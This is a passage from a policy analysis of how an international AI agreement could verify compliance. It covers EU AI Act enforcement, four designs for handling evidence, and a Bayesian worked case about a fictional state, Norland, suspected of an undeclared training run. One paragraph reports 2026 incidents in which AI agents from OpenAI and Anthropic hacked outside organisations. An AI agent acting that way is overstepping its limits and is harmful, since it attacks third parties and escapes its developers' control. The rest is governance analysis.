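The AI Act has a procedure for general-purpose models that resembles the tiered approach. According to the text on ai-act-law.eu, a panel of scientists may send a formal alert to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The panel may also send an alert if a model seems to meet the conditions for the stricter rules on systemic risk. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so an outside estimate of training compute could prompt an alert.

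The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June 2026 (era.gv.at, *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement*, 2026). When they issue an alert, they must give facts and reasons. *Article 90* lets them include information they gathered on their own initiative, which could come from a published paper or a satellite image. An alert allows the Commission to use its investigative powers, but it is not a finding.

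Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for companies whose models fall under the systemic-risk rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

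TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests and that a half-true answer can itself lead to a fine. It adds that the copyright questions were aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks or had not published the summaries of training content that the Act requires. Public information alone could support an allegation that a company failed to publish its summary, because anyone can look for it. The Commission still sensibly started with a question, since a company might argue that the rule did not apply to its model.

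An AI treaty could copy this by requiring developers to publish certain facts, such as the number of chips they operate. Anyone could then see that a declaration was missing, but not whether a published number was true.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which the companies' AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). As in the IAEA's Egyptian case, what the companies' own people had written led to questions rather than directly to a finding.

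Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and legal experts had expressed similar doubts a month earlier (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The Commission still has more leverage than any treaty body would. Its spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company that refuses to answer risks losing a large market. No international secretariat could impose that loss on the United States or China, though Daley suggests the parties could agree in advance to suspend access to each other's markets after a violation.

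### Requiring records from the start

The proposals and the nuclear cases suggest four designs for handling evidence in an AI agreement, and a treaty could combine them. The most conservative design would base findings of noncompliance only on evidence the verifier collects, and would require developers to create that evidence before and during each run.

Daley sketches such an arrangement between the United States and China. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach. There is interest in such records outside the West too. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University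 in Beijing, argues that the developer need not be the only one to hold records of what a model does.

The best argument for this design is that it would prevent the evidence problem instead of working around it. Developers have good reasons to delete checkpoints now, but the cost of keeping them is modest. At the storage price Baker and colleagues use, $90 for two terabytes, storing a thousand copies of DeepSeek-V3's weights would cost about $60,000, or roughly 1% of the reported cost of the training run. Including the extra values needed to resume training would raise that share to several per cent.

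The main objection is that only developers who declare their runs would produce records. A state with a hidden cluster would not send its logs to a joint secretariat. The verifier would therefore have the best evidence about the runs least likely to break the rules. The methods for testing the records, covered in the previous section, also need more work before verifiers can rely on them against a state that wants to cheat.

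### Letting open sources support a finding

A second design would let the political body base a finding on open-source information that several independent sources corroborate, even if inspectors found nothing. The IAEA Board came close to this with Syria in 2011, when it relied partly on satellite images. Excavation later proved the Board right.

This design makes the most sense for a finished training run whose logs are gone, because ignoring the remaining public traces would reward the developer for deleting everything else.

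In the earlier example, where a breach had a prior probability of 1% and a finding required about 95%, a finding would need four independent sources, each ten times as likely to appear if there was a breach as if there wasn't. Three would raise the probability to 91%, and four would raise it to 99%. This is a demanding standard in a field where many articles can repeat one remark, as with DeepSeek's supposed 50,000 H100s.

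The main objection, though, is that if a technical paper were enough to find a country in violation, its government would tell laboratories to publish less, and the evidence would disappear. The draft agreement would have a similar effect because Article VIII bans the publication of prohibited research. An agreement could weaken the incentive for secrecy, but not remove it, by treating a voluntary disclosure more leniently than a violation that somebody else discovered.

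### Making missing records a breach

Under a third design, a state would violate the agreement by failing to produce required records or refusing access, regardless of what it had trained. Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can either presume that uncooperative states are hiding something or define noncooperation as a separate, procedural violation. The second option is more honest because the verifier doesn't have to claim knowledge of a training run it never saw.

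A breach of this kind is also easier to prove, as with the IAEA Board's 2025 charge against Iran. The draft agreement allows large groups of chips to operate only in monitored facilities, so an undeclared cluster is a violation even if nobody can say what it computed. When the technical body can't verify what chips are doing, Article VII requires the state to switch them off. Like paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, this lets the verifier respond to uncertainty without first proving misconduct.

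The difficulty lies in setting the penalty. Let D be the penalty for a proven forbidden run, R the penalty for missing records, and q the chance that intact records would prove the run. A guilty state does better by deleting its records whenever

R < qD

If the records would expose the run 90% of the time, R has to be at least 90% of D to remove the temptation. But then a developer who loses its files in a fire faces nearly the same penalty as one who trained a forbidden model. If 1% of 500 honest runs a year ended in lost records, five innocent developers would face that penalty annually.

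An agreement could require developers to deposit hashes with both sides during training, keep the data in two places, and report any loss within a day or two. Accidental losses would then be rarer, and a developer that lost both copies and said nothing until inspectors asked would have much less of an excuse.

### Leaving judgment to each state's intelligence

The fourth design has no common standard of evidence. Each government watches the others by its own means, decides for itself whether they are cheating, and responds as it sees fit. Arms control has often worked with less oversight than this. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysed 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate are subject to no oversight.

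Scher and colleagues' draft includes much of this design. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort, and the technical body would have to pass on everything it learned. Scher and colleagues think both countries would insist on this anyway, and they are probably right, since neither country would leave what it saw as a matter of survival to an international secretariat.

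National intelligence agencies may have the best chance of finding a secret site, and they can act without waiting for a vote. The draft tries to make such sites easier to find by protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, cancelling any confidentiality contract that would silence them, and offering them and their families asylum.

One objection is that the accuser becomes the judge. Forged documents like those about uranium from Niger could lead to a strike before anyone had compared their letterheads with genuine ones. Even a correct accusation might win little support, because a government choosing between rival intelligence services would tend to believe its ally.

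### Five tests of the designs

| Design | Declared data centres | Undeclared sites | Runs before the agreement | Confidentiality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the start | Strong, if the checks work | No records to check | No duty to keep records then | Records may contain commercial and military secrets | Fast only with checks during training |
| Open sources in findings | Can contradict a declaration, rarely confirm it | Good leads, seldom proof | Often the best evidence left | Little new exposure | Slow, since papers usually follow the run |
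| Missing records as a breach | Strong | Strong once someone finds the chips | Unfair to apply backwards | Same risk as records | Fast, because a missed deadline is plain |
| National intelligence | A useful extra check | Perhaps the best chance of detection | Depends on spies and defectors | Protects the accuser's sources, not the accused's secrets | Fastest, with the highest risk of error |

Declared data centres are the easiest to verify. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit them to count chips and look for tampering, much as American and Russian inspectors did with missiles under the START treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from an Oxford-led group, finds that many AI agreements look verifiable without speculative technology.

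Undeclared sites are harder, and the draft's limit on unmonitored chips would only partly help. Sixteen H100s working at the rate DeepSeek reported for its chips would need almost six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. About two dozen such groups working together could do it in three months. Under the draft, they would count as one large cluster and need monitoring, but somebody would first have to notice that they were connected. Open sources are a poor way to notice the connection, because a group of 16 chips fits in a couple of servers, and an employee could reveal it more easily.

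No state had a duty to record training runs that finished before the agreement, and many of the resulting models are already public, so an agreement can't undo those runs. Under the draft, any further training of an old model counts as a separate run with a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the first stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used six times that much. Counting further training separately settles some arguments about which stages to count together, but it gives a state that trains a model in secret a reason to claim that the model predates the agreement. To prevent this, each state could deposit a hash of every large model's weights on the day the agreement took effect. A large model without a deposited hash would then need an explanation. The hashes would reveal nothing about the weights, though a state might be reluctant to disclose even how many military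 models it had.

Confidentiality may decide whether states accept any of the designs that need access. Daley describes a feedback loop in which monitoring reveals secrets, such as how quickly a state can bring its chips together for a large run. The state then restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which reveal more secrets.

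Open sources make this worse because analysts might be able to work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments by combining a series of harmless-looking compliance reports with satellite images and job advertisements. AI will make such inferences easier, including from data collected years earlier.

Cryptography offers a partial solution. Lawfare describes techniques that let one side run agreed code on its private data and prove the result without revealing the data. Daley would go further and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. But the research Daley cites on limiting disclosure covers only six narrow tasks, and it is still conjecture that such methods would work against a hostile state. They also cannot stop a foreign intelligence service from learning the same things in another way.

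The nuclear timetable fails most clearly on speed. At the rate DeepSeek reported, 2,048 chips would need about 16 days to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. That would leave time for five days of clarification and one for access, if the Council decided quickly. If 50,000 chips worked as efficiently, they would reach the limit in about 16 hours, before the suspected state had to acknowledge the question. The Council could call an inspection without first asking for clarification, but inspectors would still arrive after the run was over.

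Daley writes that detecting a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". For large clusters, the checks would therefore have to happen during training, with monitors or logging equipment already in the building. The verifier's best chance to detect a hidden site of that size comes earlier, while the chips are being bought, shipped and connected. This process can take months and involves suppliers outside the state's control.

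## One suspected AI training run followed from lead to decision

This section follows an invented case in which a country, Norland, has joined an agreement that requires members to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (2017) similarly uses two fictitious states to model an arms control inspection. An invented case lets a reader vary one assumption at a time and see how much the conclusion changes, but it can't show how often real states cheat.

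The threshold is within the range of existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them cap training compute, at levels between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Norland has declared no run above the threshold. The verifier's analysts notice a large new data centre in satellite images. Its owner has been hiring engineers who have run very large clusters, and then releases a surprisingly strong model. The calculations rest on these assumptions:

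- As in the earlier example, the probability of a breach is 1% before the lead. The lead as a whole is ten times as likely if there is a breach, which raises it to about 9%.
- If the agreement required training records, an inspection catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 1% of compliant states.
- If nobody kept records, an inspection catches only 10% of breaches, with the same 1% of false alarms.
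- 60% of violators and 15% of compliant states would refuse access. Where inspectors do get in, the verifier reads nothing into the state's consent.
- Each new piece of evidence is independent of the earlier ones, apart from their common link to whether there was a breach.
- A letter again needs a probability of about 2% and a finding about 95%.

It helps to picture 1,090 cases like Norland's, of which 100 are breaches and 990 are not.

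### How large was the run?

The analysts estimate that the data centre has 32,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and that the run lasted 90 days.

32,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

Norland supplied none of these numbers. Analysts can estimate a building's power from its cooling equipment, but the number of chips that power could run depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia where one building has about 42 megawatts for computing and Huawei chips equivalent to 19,000 H100s. The power figures in Epoch AI's *Estimation* imply that 42 megawatts could run about 33,000 actual H100s. If Norland's building contained Huawei chips, the same calculation would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Norland would not have had to declare.

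The company's own publicity might not be reliable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between company announcements and satellite images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee.

The chips' speed is also uncertain. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision common in training, and large runs typically achieve 30–50% of that rate. That range alone puts the total between 0.75 × 10²⁶ and 1.24 × 10²⁶ operations.

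If the whole estimate could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the run would be between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That margin assumes the analysts had good information, because Epoch AI uses a factor of three for estimates with few unknowns and a factor of 31 when both the hardware and the training time are largely guesswork.

The estimated compute is right at the threshold, so even if the run took place, there is only about an even chance that it was a breach. A 9% probability of a breach therefore implies roughly an 18% probability that a run of about this size happened. The verifier should ask Norland what the chips were doing during those 90 days. If it asks only whether anyone exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, Norland can answer "no" without revealing how the chips were used.

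### What a 9% probability justifies

Each part of the lead has an innocent explanation. The building's size is unremarkable, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of power. The company may have hired the engineers to run models for its customers. The strong model may reflect better methods, which can produce the same scores with less compute, as with DeepSeek-V3. Test scores are still suggestive, and Epoch AI has used them to identify models that probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP when their developers disclosed too little.

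With a 9% probability of a violation, the verifier should write to Norland and ask for a visit at the same time, because logs are easy to delete. If journalists ask, it can confirm that it has requested information about a facility, which it does routinely. It should not publish its compute estimate, because newspapers would leave out the factor-of-three uncertainty. The most likely mistake at this stage is to suspect a country that has done nothing wrong, which is the case for 990 of the 1,090.

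### Norland had to keep records

Suppose first that the agreement had adopted Shavit's design, with logging chips and matching training records. The assumed catch rate of 80% is a little below what designers aim for. Shavit's worked example uses 90%, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) gives about the same target for the IAEA's detection of significant diversions of nuclear material. But Shavit guarantees that rate only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because a chip's log from before the run crossed the threshold isn't evidence of a violation. The developer could have stopped there. If the factor of three is a 90% range and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the possible runs that break the rule are less than twice the threshold, so even 80% may be optimistic for Norland. The agreement could fix this by requiring records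 for every run above 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Of the 1,090 cases, inspectors would flag 80 real breaches and about 10 compliant states. A positive result therefore raises the probability of a breach to about 89%, below the 95% needed for a finding. The verifier should show Norland the discrepancy and check again, preferably with different staff and a different method. A second positive result would raise the probability to 99.8% if the two checks were independent. If the same software fault could have caused both results, the probability would stay at 89%. A clean second check would lower the probability to about 62%, so the verifier could neither accuse Norland nor close the case.

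In the meantime, it can say that some records do not match the declaration and that Norland has been asked to explain. The most likely mistake is to treat the first positive result as conclusive, when about one in nine such results is false.

A clean first inspection lowers the probability of an undeclared run to about 2%. The verifier can close the case unless new evidence appears. It can announce that it found no sign of an undeclared run at this site in this period, but it should not extend that finding to the whole country. If the verifier is wrong, it most likely missed a run only slightly above the threshold.

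### Nobody kept records

Now suppose the agreement did not require records and the company deleted its logs after the run. Inspectors can count the chips and talk to whichever engineers the company provides. The catch rate is 10% instead of zero because they might find a forgotten backup.

The visits would flag 10 violators and about 10 compliant states, so a flagged state would have about a 50% probability of being in violation. The other 1,070 of the 1,090 visits would find no breach, including 90 of the 100 visits to violators. A state that passed would therefore still have about an 8% probability of being in violation, only slightly lower than before the visit.

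The visit may still be worth making, if only to count the chips and correct the estimate of the run's size. But the verifier should put most of its effort into evidence the company cannot delete, such as suppliers' invoices and testimony from former employees. It should announce that the visit could neither confirm nor rule out an undeclared run, because there were no records to examine. "Inspectors found no evidence of a violation" would also be true, but nearly everyone would misread it. The most likely mistake is to close the case because an inspection has taken place, especially if Norland's government has cooperated and everyone wants the matter finished.

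### Norland refuses

If Norland refuses access, the probability rises to about 29%. Shavit compares the situation to a financial audit, where refusing to cooperate is itself "an indication of guilt". With these assumptions, refusal is only a modest indication, because about 148 compliant states would refuse, compared with 60 violators.

The verifier should offer an inspection that protects Norland's secrets and look for evidence it can get without Norland's permission. It can announce that it asked for access and Norland refused, which Norland can hardly dispute. It should not announce what it thinks the refusal means, because at 29% the most likely mistake is to treat the refusal as an admission of noncompliance.

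For further leads, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests financial intelligence about chip rentals and hiring, and interviews with researchers and people close to them. Baker and colleagues point out that a secret data centre also involves construction workers, suppliers, and finance and legal staff. Suppose a former employee now describes a training job with dates and a chip count that fit the estimate, and gives details that have never been public. If this account is ten times as likely when there is a breach as when there is none, the probability of a breach rises to about 80%.

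The verifier would need to know what the witness stood to gain. Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of paying whistleblowers but acknowledge that this may look like paying citizens to betray their country. Baker and colleagues would guard against invented stories by paying only for allegations that somebody can confirm independently. That rule would be hard to apply here because Norland's refusal prevents confirmation.

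At a probability of 80%, the verifier should report the case to the agreement's political body. If the treaty makes refusing an inspection a violation, the body can act on the refusal without deciding whether the run happened. It could also demand that Norland switch off the chips until inspectors get in. The verifier can say publicly that it has credible information from more than one source, which it can't test without access. It should not announce that the run took place, since one in five accusations made at this probability would be false. But if the political body does nothing, it will now probably let a violator go. One more independent lead of the same strength would raise the probability to about 98%, enough for a finding under the earlier standard, even though no inspector had entered the building.

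### Different starting points

The 1% and the tenfold ratio are guesses, and analysts who disagree about them will get different results. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) notes that this method has also been controversial in radar work because it requires assuming a starting probability. In the table, 3% corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% before the lead, and 30% to about 4%.

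| What happens next | 3% after the lead | 9% after the lead | 30% after the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records required, positive result | 71% | 89% | 97% |
| Records required, clean result | 0.6% | 2% | 8% |
| No records, positive result | 24% | 50% | 81% |
| No records, clean result | 3% | 8% | 28% |
| Access refused | 11% | 29% | 63% |
| Access refused, then a further independent lead | 55% | 80% | 94% |

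An analyst who initially sees a 30% chance of a violation could support a finding of noncompliance after one positive inspection, while a colleague who starts at 3% would want another check. They would disagree much more about a refusal to allow an inspection. Without records, an inspection that finds nothing would not change either analyst's mind.

The lead also affects how strongly an inspection result indicates a violation. Inspectors who flagged a state in a routine check without a lead would be right only about 45% of the time. In its most aggressive scenario, Epoch AI projected about 80 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027. If all 80 were compliant and inspectors checked each once, they would more likely than not raise at least one false alarm.

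Whether the pieces of evidence are independent matters as much as the starting point. Suppose the analysts reached their ratio of 10 by multiplying 2 for the images, 2 for the hiring and 2.5 for the model. A company that builds a large data centre for any purpose has to hire people to run it, so the hiring may add no further evidence once the analysts have seen the building. If so, the ratio would be 5, and the probability after the lead would be just under 5%.

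The refusal may be less informative too. If the building belongs to Norland's military, perhaps 45% of compliant states would keep inspectors out, compared with 15% for data centres in general. And if the former employee had read press reports about the building before talking to the verifier, the account might deserve a ratio of 3 instead of 10. With all three changes, the 80% falls to about 17%. A reasonable analyst might make each of these changes without any new facts about Norland.

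### What an inspection has to add

The tiered approach works only if the verifier learns more from an inspection than from the lead. Let d be the share of breaches that an inspection catches and f the share of compliant states it wrongly flags. A positive result multiplies the odds of a breach by d/f, and a clean result multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f).

A clean inspection must divide the odds of a violation by at least 10 to cancel a lead that multiplied them by 10. With a 1% false alarm rate, the inspection needs a catch rate of about 90% to do this. With an 80% catch rate, a clean result leaves a 2% probability that Norland is in violation, twice the probability before the lead. That may be acceptable, but it doesn't fully cancel the lead. With a 10% catch rate, a clean result divides the odds by only 1.1.

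False alarms matter more for a positive result. Raising the probability of a violation from 9% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of about 188. One inspection that wrongly flags 1% of compliant states can't do this even if it catches every violator, because its ratio is at most 100. If it catches 80% of violators, it can wrongly flag only about 0.4% of compliant states.

Physical measurements can provide stronger evidence. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) describes a design for detecting nuclear warheads in orbit with a 90% detection probability and a 0.1% false positive rate. A positive result with those error rates has a likelihood ratio of 900, which would raise the probability in Norland's case from 9% to about 99%. The design still requires a second inspection after every positive result, at closer range or with a higher dose of radiation. No method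 for checking training records has yet shown error rates like these against a state that wants to cheat.

Without records, a positive inspection has a ratio of 10, the same as the images, hiring and new model that prompted the visit. A positive result is then only another lead, and inspections seldom produce one. If the agreement still accepted only inspectors' evidence, visits would miss 90 of the 100 violators, and the verifier could not reliably tell the other 10 from the 10 innocent states it had also flagged.
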